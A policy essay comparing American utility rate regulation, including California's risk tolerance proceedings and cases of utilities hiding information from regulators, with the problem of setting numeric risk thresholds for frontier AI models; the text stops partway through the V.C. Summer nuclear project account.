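# What utility rate regulation teaches regulators who set numeric AI risk thresholds

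## What a rate case is and what an AI risk threshold is

In utility rate regulation, a public agency decides what a monopoly supplier of electricity, gas or water may charge. In the United States, a commission sets these prices through a rate case, a formal proceeding in which the company proposes new prices, other parties support or oppose them, and the commission rules. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable harm, stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used risk thresholds for decades. Governments and companies have only begun to discuss them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

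Regulators who set utility rates or AI risk thresholds need facts that the regulated firm knows and they cannot easily check. Economists call this problem information asymmetry. American utility commissions have dealt with it for more than a century, and their record shows what regulators tried and how firms responded. Few writers have compared that record with AI policy, so most of the lessons for AI regulators are inferences.

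### Why utilities have regulated prices

Running a second set of power lines down a street that already has one usually wastes money. When one firm can serve an area at lower cost than two or more could, economists call this a natural monopoly. According to Joskow and Schmalensee (2024) in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, the standard reason for regulating electricity prices is that a single firm is the cheapest arrangement but, if left alone, could charge far more than its costs. Beecher, in *Economic Regulation of Utility Infrastructure*, calls the firm's core customers captive because they have few or no other choices.

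Investors also face a risk, because a utility puts money into poles, wires and substations that last for decades and have little other use. Once these are built, a government under pressure from voters could hold prices below cost, and the owners could not move their assets elsewhere. Joskow and Schmalensee therefore count protecting investors, as well as customers, among the goals of regulation. Beecher describes the result as a social compact in which the company accepts an obligation to serve and a public review of its prices, and in return has a claim to just compensation. The idea is older than the electricity industry. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court drew on English common law in treating certain businesses as "affected with a public interest".

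State commissions began to take over utility rate regulation in 1905. By 2017 the investor-owned companies they supervised served 71 percent of American electricity customers, and publicly owned utilities and cooperatives served the rest.

### How a rate case runs

Between three and seven commissioners decide the case. In most states the governor appoints them with the legislature's approval; in ten states voters elect them. They rely on a staff of engineers, accountants, lawyers and economists. Joskow's survey of 14 states found 27 people on staff in Vermont and 1,218 in California. The utility is the main party. Other parties with the right to give and challenge evidence are called intervenors, and they include consumer advocates, environmental groups and large industrial customers. A household may represent itself, but the cost keeps out nearly everyone except very large users.

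The utility usually starts the case, and tends to do so when it can argue for a profitable change. The parties work from a test year, twelve months whose costs and sales represent the period ahead. It is either the last full year, adjusted for known changes, or a forecast. In the first phase, the commission fixes the revenue requirement, the total that the company may collect in a year. The company, the staff and the intervenors file testimony on whether each cost is reasonable, and accountants may search the company's books for spending that customers should not have to cover, such as the Red Sox tickets for the chief executive's family that Joskow and Schmalensee mention. In the second phase, rate design, the commission divides the total among households, shops and factories and sets tariffs to collect each share.

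Parties increasingly settle some or all of this and bring the agreement to the commission for approval. If they don't settle, the commission issues a decision explaining its reasons, which may run to hundreds of pages. The utility can appeal to the courts if it thinks the decision is too harsh, as can intervenors who think it is too generous. The new prices stay in force until the next case, apart from automatic adjustments for costs such as fuel.

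The revenue requirement itself comes from one line of arithmetic:

**revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)**

The rate base is the value of the capital on which the utility may earn a return. American regulators generally take the original cost of the plant and subtract the depreciation to date. The allowed return is the percentage profit on that capital that the regulator builds into prices. Depreciation gives investors their money back year by year, and the return pays them for having put it in. For an invented utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8 percent, the sum might look like this:

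| Item | $ million per year |
|---|---|
| Operating costs | 1,200 |
| Depreciation | 400 |
| Taxes | 100 |
| Return (8 percent of $10 billion) | 800 |
| **Revenue requirement** | **2,500** |

If the utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Accountants can find most of these figures in the company's books. The return is harder to determine because, although bonds and preferred stock carry known rates, somebody has to estimate what ordinary shareholders require. Much of the argument in a rate case is about that estimate. Joskow and Schmalensee give an example in which half the capital is debt at 8 percent, a tenth is preferred stock at 6 percent and the remaining 40 percent is ordinary equity. Debt and preferred stock contribute 4.6 percentage points, so an overall return of 8 percent leaves shareholders with 8.5 percent. If a witness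 argues for 9.5 percent instead, the overall return would rise by 0.4 points. For the invented utility, that increase comes to $40 million a year, or 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The law requires rates to be "just and reasonable". In practice, customers should pay no more than it takes to give the company a reasonable opportunity, though not a guarantee, to recover its efficiently incurred costs, including a fair return. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court declined to prescribe a formula, holding that "it is the result reached not the method employed which is controlling". Rates that let the company operate, keep its finances sound, attract capital and compensate investors for risk will be upheld, even if another method would have produced a higher figure. This gives commissions a good deal of discretion. *Today's ratemaking challenges for utility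 regulators*, a review of current practice, treats fairness as a subjective term that regulators must nevertheless set bounds on.

A company whose prices follow its costs has little reason to cut those costs. Incentive regulation tries to fix this by letting a firm keep part of the gain when it beats a target set in advance, and a majority of states now apply some version of it to electricity distribution. A separate, older worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Commissioners are typically political appointees, legislatures control their budgets, and senior staff have their own careers to consider. Joskow and Schmalensee add that political pressure can also push prices too low for investors to recover the money they put in.

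Music royalties go through a similar procedure. American law gives internet radio and streaming services a statutory license, which lets them use songs or recordings on set terms if they pay a rate fixed by the government. Congress once set the rate itself, choosing two cents per use for songs in 1909 and not changing it until 1976. Today the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges appointed by the Librarian of Congress, sets the rates, generally for five years at a time. One judge must know copyright law and another economics. Ruwe (2025), a sitting judge, describes the procedure in *Past and Present Copyright Tribunals for Setting Royalties in the United States*. Each proceeding opens with three months of voluntary negotiation, and the Board may adopt a settlement as the rate for everyone under the license. If the parties don't settle, each side must file its written case, with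 witnesses and exhibits, before it can demand documents from the other. Rebuttals follow, and then the Board issues its determination. The Register of Copyrights reviews the determination for legal error, and the losing side can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Writers on AI policy use "threshold" for limits on different quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these thresholds by the quantity each one limits.

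A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The Act classifies general-purpose models above this threshold as posing systemic risk and puts stricter duties on their providers. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can forecast training computation early and measure it easily. But it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

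A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers added safeguards. For example, in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unreported flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of hardened systems without human direction. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level, which requires stronger safeguards.

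A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. The usual example comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible AI version, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

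The difference between capability and risk matters because the same capability can do more or less damage depending on who has access to it and how well the targets defend themselves. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) criticize capability thresholds because they capture the possibility of harm but often leave out circumstances, such as the threat landscape, that determine how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues agree that risk thresholds are better in principle but think risk estimates are too unreliable to base many decisions on them alone. They recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out what capability would push a model past that level, and basing most decisions on the capability. Their proposal allows risk estimates to be used more directly as they improve.

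### What law and company policy use at the end of 2026

Company safety policies mainly use capability thresholds. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, a count cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Some are worded much like risk thresholds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 contained no cyber threshold.

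The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that uses the term "risk thresholds" but defines the critical threshold by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, without reference to probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give to someone building a biological weapon, because it identifies a real concern but provides no number to enforce.

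These policies also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework that August. Two weeks after the report, the company put Astra in the Critical category.

European Union law relies on a compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. A 2026 amendment postponed many of the AI Act's other duties but not those for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. In the United States, Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework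 by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Anterola and colleagues report that the California and New York laws both define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk threshold also needs a probability, which these definitions lack. The European Act sorts AI systems into risk categories, but Koessler and colleagues point out that the boundaries between them are not based on likelihood and severity.

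So no known law limits the probability of harm from a frontier model. One may still exist, because the laws described above come from only the European Union and three American states. Narrower systems, such as driverless cars, may have their own rules.

### How far rates resemble AI risk

An agency that wrote the first such limit would have to borrow its procedures from somewhere. One reason to look at rate regulation is that a rate and a risk threshold are both public numbers that bind private firms, and in both cases the firms hold most of the relevant facts. Joskow and Schmalensee assume that a utility will know more than its regulator about its own costs and effort, however thoroughly the regulator investigates. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that California's SB 53 relies on AI developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence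 behind them, because the developers hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies report. That is difficult when, as Anterola and colleagues observe, companies often rely on internal proprietary tests and outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A utility gains if the commission believes its costs are high, so it is tempted to overstate them, and an AI developer is similarly tempted to understate its risks to the agency. Koessler and colleagues list the developer's incentive among the arguments against risk thresholds, because thresholds may reward artificially low estimates.

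In both settings, the regulator also deals with the same company repeatedly. A utility files a new rate case every few years, knowing that what it reveals in one can affect the next. A developer that releases several models a year would return far sooner. It is fairly safe to infer that developers would learn to manage an agency's expectations much as utilities have.

Rate cases and AI risk thresholds are least alike in how the numbers can be checked afterwards. At the end of the year, a commission can compare the forecast of $1,200 million in operating costs with the utility's books, which are kept under a uniform system of accounts. It can also refuse to let the utility pass on costs it has already incurred. Joskow and Schmalensee cite Georgia's commission, which in 2023 disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. Nobody can check a small probability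 in this way. Suppose an agency limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in 10,000 per year. A developer exactly at the limit has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and a developer at ten times the limit has a 99 percent chance, so a decade without one hardly helps the agency tell them apart.

The inputs to an AI risk threshold are also much less certain than a utility's accounts. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their model's other values as illustrative. By contrast, parties to a rate case may spend weeks on a single percentage point. Rate regulation still has its difficulties. A commission can see what a utility spent but not what a better-run utility would have spent, and some commissions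 have had to judge risk as well as cost, as California's did in the risk tolerance proceeding covered in the next section.

Market structure also differs. A distribution utility has a territory to itself and cannot move its wires to another state. Developers compete, and Anterola and colleagues argue that when one adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, the others come under pressure to match it. A limit negotiated with one company at a time, as rates are, would therefore be hard to maintain, and a common minimum standard looks more workable. The agency would also lack the commission's main source of leverage, since it does not set the developer's prices and cannot offer a fair return in exchange for cooperation. Competition does let a regulator compare firms doing similar work. But Joskow and Schmalensee think utility regulators still make too little use of such comparisons, even though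 about 135 American distribution companies report under the same accounts. An AI agency would have only a few developers to compare, and their tests do not match.

Rates and AI thresholds also differ in what can happen when the number is wrong. If a commission sets the invented utility's price half a cent too high, customers overpay $100 million a year until the next case lowers the price. An AI threshold that is too strict can be corrected in a similar way, since it delays useful products but the agency can relax it. If the threshold is too loose, the agency may find out only when the disaster it was supposed to prevent happens. Setting a tolerable number, watching the results and adjusting, as rate regulators do, is therefore safe for AI only to the extent that smaller incidents give warning before large ones.

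Experts have already objected to comparisons of this kind. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants objected that frontier systems are new and keep changing, that data on past incidents are scarce, and that a general-purpose system has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of the discussion, lists these objections under the heading "Beware the analogy". Other participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people in it began to discuss thresholds.

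The warning applies more strongly to copying another industry's number than to copying its procedures, because an agency can decide who must file evidence and who may challenge it without a long accident record. But some rate procedures depend on observed outcomes. A utility commission can correct a forecast once actual costs are known, and an AI agency that borrowed that step would need something else to measure.

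## Deciding what the number measures

Before an agency can limit a risk, it has to decide what to count. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's large electricity and gas companies, has worked on that decision for more than a decade. The companies now put dollar values on the dangers their equipment creates and on the effect of their safety work. The commission has still not adopted a rule for how much danger is acceptable.

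### From San Bruno to dollar values

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. The explosion changed what utilities had to file before a rate case. The *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026) traces California's risk rules back to it. PG&E filed the report with Southern California Edison (SCE) and two Sempra companies, SoCalGas and SDG&E, which supply gas and electricity in the south of the state.

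In 2014 the commission began requiring a risk filing ahead of each rate case. The utility lists the accidents it considers most serious, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and proposes work to reduce them. Commission staff evaluate the filing and intervenors comment on it before the utility asks for the money. By 2016 the commission had found that the utilities' risk models were not good enough for this purpose. The models lacked, among other things, an explicit risk tolerance and a method for choosing the best mix of projects. The commission meant to adopt tolerance standards eventually, but wanted better modeling of probabilities first.

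A 2018 settlement standardized the method. Each utility converted harm to safety, reliability and finances into one score, then multiplied it by the likelihood of the event. Such a score can rank projects, but it can't show whether a project is worth its price, because it isn't in dollars. In 2022 the commission replaced the scores with standard dollar values. Utilities now divide the dollar value of the risk a project removes by the project's cost.

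To make this conversion in its 2024 filing, PG&E simulated a severe accident many times and valued each death, or its equivalent in injuries, at $15.23 million. It then applied a multiplier that rises with the size of the disaster. For a simulated accident with eight deaths, the multiplier raised the loss from about $122 million to $228 million. For one with 14 deaths, it raised the loss from $213 million to $746 million. The second accident had 75 percent more deaths, but PG&E counted more than three times the loss. Someone had to choose how steeply the multiplier rises, because that could not be determined from the accident data.

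Customers pay for these decisions. A draft of CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* puts wildfire work at 27 percent of PG&E's revenue requirement in 2024 and 17 percent of SCE's and SDG&E's. For a typical household, that came to between $250 and $490 a year. When The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer advocate, asked SCE what affordability limits it had applied when planning to strengthen its grid, SCE said it had none specific to that work.

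### What the staff proposed

The commission's safety staff found SCE's answer troubling, because without a limit a utility could justify any amount of spending. In CPUC's *Overall Residual Risk, Risk Tolerance and Simple Optimization* (2024), they argued that utilities were already setting a risk tolerance when they chose which projects to propose. If the commission set one openly, the parties could argue about the standard once instead of about every stretch of power line.

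Staff first wanted utilities to keep the whole probability distribution for each risk, meaning every possible loss and its chance of happening, instead of reducing it to a single figure. Averages can mislead when a model uses them in further calculations. Adding up the bad-case figures for several risks usually overstates the total, because the bad cases seldom all happen together. A single figure also doesn't show the chance that two related failures happen at once.

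They also wanted a measure of tail risk, the rare and very large losses at the far end of the distribution. Suppose one hazard has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Multiplying chance by loss gives $10 million a year for both. Other measures separate them:

| Measure | 1-in-10 chance of $100 million | 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion |
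|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss at the 99th percentile | $100 million | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 10 percent of years | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1 percent of years | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1 percent of years | $100 million | $10 billion |

The worst 1 percent of 1,000 typical years is ten years. The frequent hazard causes its $100 million loss in all ten. The rare one causes $10 billion in one of them and nothing in the other nine, an average of $1 billion. The 99th percentile gives the opposite ranking, because the rare disaster happens too seldom to affect it. Staff preferred the tail average partly for this reason. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff. At 10 percent the two hazards tie, and at 0.1 percent the rare one looks a hundred times worse. Staff left the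 cutoff for the commission to choose after consulting the parties.

Staff proposed expressing the tolerance itself as an exceedance curve, which gives the largest acceptable loss at each probability. In the simplest version, probability times loss is the same at every point on the curve. If that product were $10 million, the curve would allow both hazards in the table. Staff would then lower the curve for rare events to reflect an aversion to disasters. If the lowered curve allowed a loss of no more than $2 billion at a probability of 1 in 1,000, the frequent hazard could still pass, but the rare one would fail.

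Staff did not want tail averages in the benefit-cost ratio, however. In their example, a set of projects costs $100 and reduces average risk by $80, a ratio of 0.8. The same projects reduce the tail average by $320, a ratio of 3.2. A utility that used the second figure could justify almost any project. Staff thought that if the public would pay extra to avoid disasters, the commission should keep using the average and accept ratios below 1.

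It was also unclear how many tolerances the state needed. With a single limit of $100 million for a whole utility, one cyberattack causing $99 million of harm would count as tolerable, which staff thought nobody would accept. They suggested starting with six limits, three for wildfire and three for all other risks, with each set covering safety, reliability and financial loss, though a full set of limits could run to 60.

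Finally, staff proposed a forum of agencies, utilities and intervenors whose consensus would represent California residents. In the meantime, utilities would set interim tolerances, beginning with SCE's 2026 risk filing. The state might later move to the British approach of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

### The objections and the 2025 decision

Almost every party opposed the forum. CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) records doubts that the forum's members could represent Californians or would ever agree, and complaints that staff had not defined it well. Only the commission's Public Advocates Office, which represents ratepayers, took no position.

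PG&E and TURN usually oppose each other on spending, but both rejected exceedance curves and tail averages. PG&E argued that a constant curve would tolerate events with enormous tails, as it does for the $10 billion hazard in the table. TURN called the curves complex, opaque and open to manipulation by the utilities, and said that staff had never explained how to derive one. It also objected that a tail average, unlike an expected value, ignores most of the distribution. The large industrial customers supported both measures, though the commission noted that they gave little reason for supporting the curves.

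Most parties accepted probability distributions for the size of a loss, at least where the data allowed, but several did not want the commission to require them. Staff had also proposed a distribution for likelihood. The Utility Reform Network (TURN) replied that a probability of a probability makes no sense, and PG&E called the change mathematically incorrect. In later comments on the draft decision, TURN went further and argued that risk itself should remain one number (The Utility Reform Network, 2025). A regulator must take some average of distributions before ranking them or calculating a benefit-cost ratio, and the expected value is the same at whichever step the regulator takes it.

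TURN is right about the arithmetic, but its argument holds only if the public cares about expected loss alone. Someone can prefer facing the $100 million hazard to the $10 billion one without making a mathematical error. The choice of measure also has financial consequences, because measures that emphasize disasters make more safety projects look worthwhile, and utilities earn a return on the capital they spend.

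The parties also disagreed about procedure. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (MGRA), a community group active on wildfire, considered the staff's process impractical and asked for a separate proceeding. The utilities agreed and complained that the schedule was too short for such an important question. PG&E wanted the commission to study aviation, nuclear power, dams and other fields first. TURN did not want a tolerance at all. It thought the commission could get the same benefit by tracking how much risk remained and making utilities show the best set of projects for a given budget.

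On August 28, 2025, the commission defined risk tolerance as the most risk that ratepayers would accept across the whole system after safety work, weighed against the cost of reducing it further. The 2016 definition referred to whatever risk "an entity or its stakeholders" would accept and did not mention cost. The commission agreed that tolerance mattered but declined to set one, finding that the practical and substantive problems needed more work, and left them to a later proceeding.

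The commission did adopt some of the groundwork. Utilities must now give the consequences of an accident as a probability distribution, a change the commission called relatively uncontroversial. Likelihood stays a single figure, but risk becomes a distribution from which an average or a tail value can be taken, a change TURN opposed. Utilities must also report the total risk remaining on their systems and show the best set of projects at 85, 90, 95 and 100 percent of their forecast budget. These budget scenarios let commissioners see how much safety they would give up by spending less, without declaring any level of risk acceptable.

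### The second attempt

MGRA later called the 2024–25 effort the commission's first serious attempt to address risk tolerance. The second began on April 30, 2026, when the commission filed the final order opening a new rulemaking (2026). The draft order had asked whether the commission should compare utility risk with risks that Californians accept in daily life, such as car accidents, drownings and house fires. EPUC and Indicated Shippers, which represent large energy users, asked for a lasting but flexible tolerance framework and tied it to affordable rates.

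In July, CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) distinguished between adopting a standard, a rule every utility must meet, and adopting a framework, which could leave more room for judgment. The commissioner also asked whether any tolerance should cover only catastrophes and whether affordability should affect it.

The utilities filed their survey of other industries on July 31. They reported that regulators often set the baseline and companies add their own limits. They also argued that regulators in aviation and nuclear power, the fields they considered most like their own, aim to prevent catastrophes and don't tell companies to manage risk by expected value alone. This is useful evidence, although the utilities have an interest in the answer. Eleven days later, in CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Directing Filing of Additional Information Within 10 Days*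 (2026), the judge asked the utilities to provide the notes behind the survey and to say whether they had used any of its approaches in their own filings.

The July schedule called for a new staff proposal on November 16, a workshop on November 30 and first comments on December 8. Staff would revise the proposal in January 2027, and other parties could offer their own in February. The commission is aiming for a proposed decision in the last quarter of 2027. So at the start of December 2026, 16 years after San Bruno, California has a definition of risk tolerance but no standard.

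### Absolute or added risk in AI

The California proceedings were not about AI, so applying their dispute to it requires inference. An AI agency would first have to choose between the total risk of some harm and the part that a model adds. California's commission asks for the total risk that remains on a utility's system. Writers on AI often prefer the added part, which they call marginal risk. For example, the cybercrime threshold that Koessler and colleagues sketched limits only the risk that a system adds.

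It makes sense to count only the risk a model adds, because criminals attacked computers before language models existed and a developer should not have to answer for all of those attacks. But the added risk depends on the baseline, the world without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed comparing a model with what people could already do using existing technology such as web search. An agency could instead compare each new model with those already on the market.

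The second baseline changes over time. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 percent, and no release may raise it more than 0.2 percentage points above its level on the day before that release. If five developers release models on different days and each model adds 0.2 points, the chance doubles to 2 percent even though all five have complied. If the agency had fixed the baseline at 1 percent, the second release would have broken the limit.

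A fixed baseline has its own problems. It lets the first developer use up the whole allowance, and it could block a model that adds almost no risk because an equally dangerous one is already free to download. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework dealt with this case by letting the company relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The provision makes sense for one company deciding alone, but if every developer had one, a single careless release could loosen the limit for all of them.

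Old baselines are also hard to reconstruct. When California's staff wanted utilities to describe their risk back to 2006, SCE objected that any estimate would be extremely hypothetical. An AI agency could avoid some of this trouble by publishing a baseline estimate when it adopts the limit, then reporting the risk that each model adds and the total increase since that date.

### One model or a whole developer

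A limit on each model's risk does not cap the total risk, which can grow with the number of models. Suppose an agency allows each model a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If failures were independent, a developer with ten models at that limit would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a year, and five such developers would together have about a 1-in-200 chance. If several models shared a flaw, they would be more likely to fail in the same year. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be somewhat lower, but the worst year would be much worse.

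A limit on the developer would cover models it uses only internally and risks such as the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). It would also remove the incentive to divide one risky product into several. But it would need a rule for dividing the allowed risk among models, and staff's cyberattack example suggests a single total would be too crude.

Aviation regulators set different kinds of requirements for aircraft and airlines. The one-in-a-billion figure per flight-hour applies to the design of an aircraft's systems. According to the utilities' survey, the Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines to have a process for managing safety but sets no universal number for them. An AI agency could put a numeric limit on a model and make broader demands of the company running it. The agency would still need its own estimate for the industry as a whole, because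 no single developer can see that total.

### Averages and disasters

The case for looking beyond the average seems strong for the worst AI risks, since a society can recover from many small losses more easily than from one enormous loss. But the tail average that California's staff favored would not help much. For any hazard with less than a 1 percent annual chance, the average over the worst 1 percent of years is the expected loss multiplied by 100. Consider a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion loss and a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss. Both have an expected loss of $10 million and a tail average of $1 billion, so regulators could not use the tail average to distinguish a bad cyberattack from something close to a national disaster.

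An agency could move the cutoff further out, but then it would be averaging outcomes that nobody has observed. Separate limits for a few levels of harm look more practical, with a much lower probability allowed at each higher level. These limits would be a few points on an exceedance curve, which are easier to explain than the whole curve. TURN's complaint about manipulation would still apply. A developer that estimates a probability of 1 in 100,000 is relying mostly on a model of events that have never happened, and a small change in the assumptions could move the result across the limit.

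### Risk itself or a capability standing in for it

The main argument against numeric risk thresholds is that such probabilities are hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues, who made this argument in 2024, also saw advantages. They thought risk thresholds would tie a company's decisions to the harm that society cares about, and would let it compare different dangers on one scale and put its safety effort where it does the most good. Their other objections were the temptation to produce low estimates and the hard moral trade-offs involved in naming an acceptable level of harm. As a compromise, they proposed using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. They thought that in the long run regulators were better placed than companies to say how much risk is acceptable.

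In work published since then, Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds, which strengthens the case for measuring risk itself. But Anterola and colleagues' figure for cybercrime damage has a tenfold range, which shows how hard measuring it would be. Some writers have also proposed numeric limits for AI, discussed in a later section.

Developers have mostly been cautious about numeric risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has treated them as appealing in principle but hard to apply while the science of estimating AI risk is immature. This position could still be right even though it is convenient for companies that would rather not be bound by a number. In California, the consumer advocate and the utilities both attacked the staff's measures, and some of their technical objections were sound.

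Capability thresholds still imply a level of acceptable risk. A developer that releases a model just below its threshold has accepted whatever risk that model carries, much as California's utilities accept some risk through the projects they leave out. Unlike with the utilities, nobody outside the company can see how large that risk is. An agency could begin by requiring developers to file the risk estimate behind each capability threshold, including the baseline, the range of uncertainty and the harms it leaves out. It could study those filings before making any figure binding, as California's commission did when it required distributions and left the tolerance for later. But that commission first said in 2016 that standards would follow once the groundwork was done, so an AI agency that takes this route would do well to set a date for making figures binding.

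## Getting evidence from the firm that holds it

An agency can order developers to file the risk estimate behind each threshold, but it also has to find out whether the estimate is honest and what the developer left out. Utility commissions have the same problem with costs. Their legal tools work fairly well on recorded facts that the commission knows to ask about. Even so, a utility in South Carolina kept a damaging review of its nuclear project from regulators for almost two years.

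### The tools of a rate case

A utility that wants higher prices carries the burden of proof, so it loses if its evidence is insufficient. Payne's *Private (Utility) Regulators* gives an example from Virginia, where regulators rejected most of Dominion Energy's $6 billion plan to modernize its grid. They agreed with the state's consumer counsel that the plan was "significantly lacking in detail", and they did not have to design a better one.

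*Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) explains how the same rule works against a commission that wants to lower prices. American agencies must base their decisions on evidence in the record, and courts can overturn decisions that lack it. A utility asking for an increase supplies that evidence itself, but when its costs fall it has no reason to file, so the commission has to collect enough evidence to justify a cut. Consumer groups can do little to help because they have no regular access to the company's records outside a case. Payne notes that Duke Energy once went 27 years in South Carolina without a full rate case.

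Commissions also publish lists of the schedules, calculations and testimony that an application must contain. Every company then answers the same questions in the same format, and staff can send back an incomplete filing. But a company can provide everything on the list and still tell the commission little, as California's utilities did with their risk scores.

A uniform system of accounts assigns each type of cost to a fixed category, so regulators can compare spending across years and companies. A company can still put a cost in the wrong category. Barron Stone, a senior business analyst in Duke's accounting department, alleged that the company had understated its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000. According to Fremeth and Holburn, Duke had allegedly charged expenses from unregulated businesses to its regulated accounts and misreported $84 million in insurance rebates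 on its nuclear plants. By understating its income, Duke could earn more than North Carolina's commission allowed. The commission did not notice for almost three years, until an insider alerted it. Duke settled the case in 2002.

Staff and intervenors can ask for what a filing leaves out by sending written questions, usually called data requests, which the company must answer by a deadline. A named employee takes responsibility for each answer and may have to defend it under oath. The requests can cover drafts, emails and the spreadsheets behind a forecast. But staff and intervenors need some idea of what exists in order to ask for it, and the company can refuse to hand over legal advice.

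A company may also object that an answer contains trade secrets. The commission can then issue a protective order, which lets staff and approved experts read the full document if they promise to keep it confidential, while the public gets a redacted copy. If the company marks too much as secret, the commission can order it to release more. Opponents can test sensitive evidence this way, but the public must rely on people who can't fully explain what they saw. Payne recommends complete transparency for utilities instead. Complete transparency is easier to defend for a monopoly, which has no local rival to copy its plans, than for competing AI developers.

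Auditors check a company's filings against its internal records. They are good at catching false entries and costs recorded in the wrong account. They can do much less with a forecast, because the records that would confirm it don't exist yet. Commissions once did many of their audits during rate cases, then moved toward regular monitoring as the cases became less frequent.

### The missing review at V.C. Summer

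In 2009 South Carolina's utility commission approved two new reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear plant. SCANA, the parent company of South Carolina Electric & Gas, owned 55 percent of the project, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper owned the rest. Under a 2007 state law, SCANA could charge customers for financing costs during construction. As long as it kept to the approved schedule and budget, opponents could not later challenge the spending as unwise. SCANA therefore had a strong reason to make the official schedule look achievable.

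By 2015 the project was late and over budget. Through an outside law firm, the owners hired the engineering company Bechtel to review it. That fall, Bechtel's team estimated that one reactor would be 18 to 26 months late and the other 24 to 32 months late. Bechtel's final report, in February 2016, omitted those estimates but warned that the construction plans did not reflect conditions at the site. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which sued SCANA in 2020, the delays threatened more than $1 billion in federal tax credits.

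In May 2016 SCANA asked the utility commission to approve a larger budget and a new schedule, with both reactors finished by August 2020. It did not tell the commission what Bechtel had found. The commission approved the changes that November and added about $831 million to the budget.

Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. On July 31 the owners abandoned the project after spending about $9 billion. State legislators held hearings and learned of the Bechtel review. SCANA argued that the review was confidential legal work, but Santee Cooper gave a copy to Governor Henry McMaster, who published it in September.

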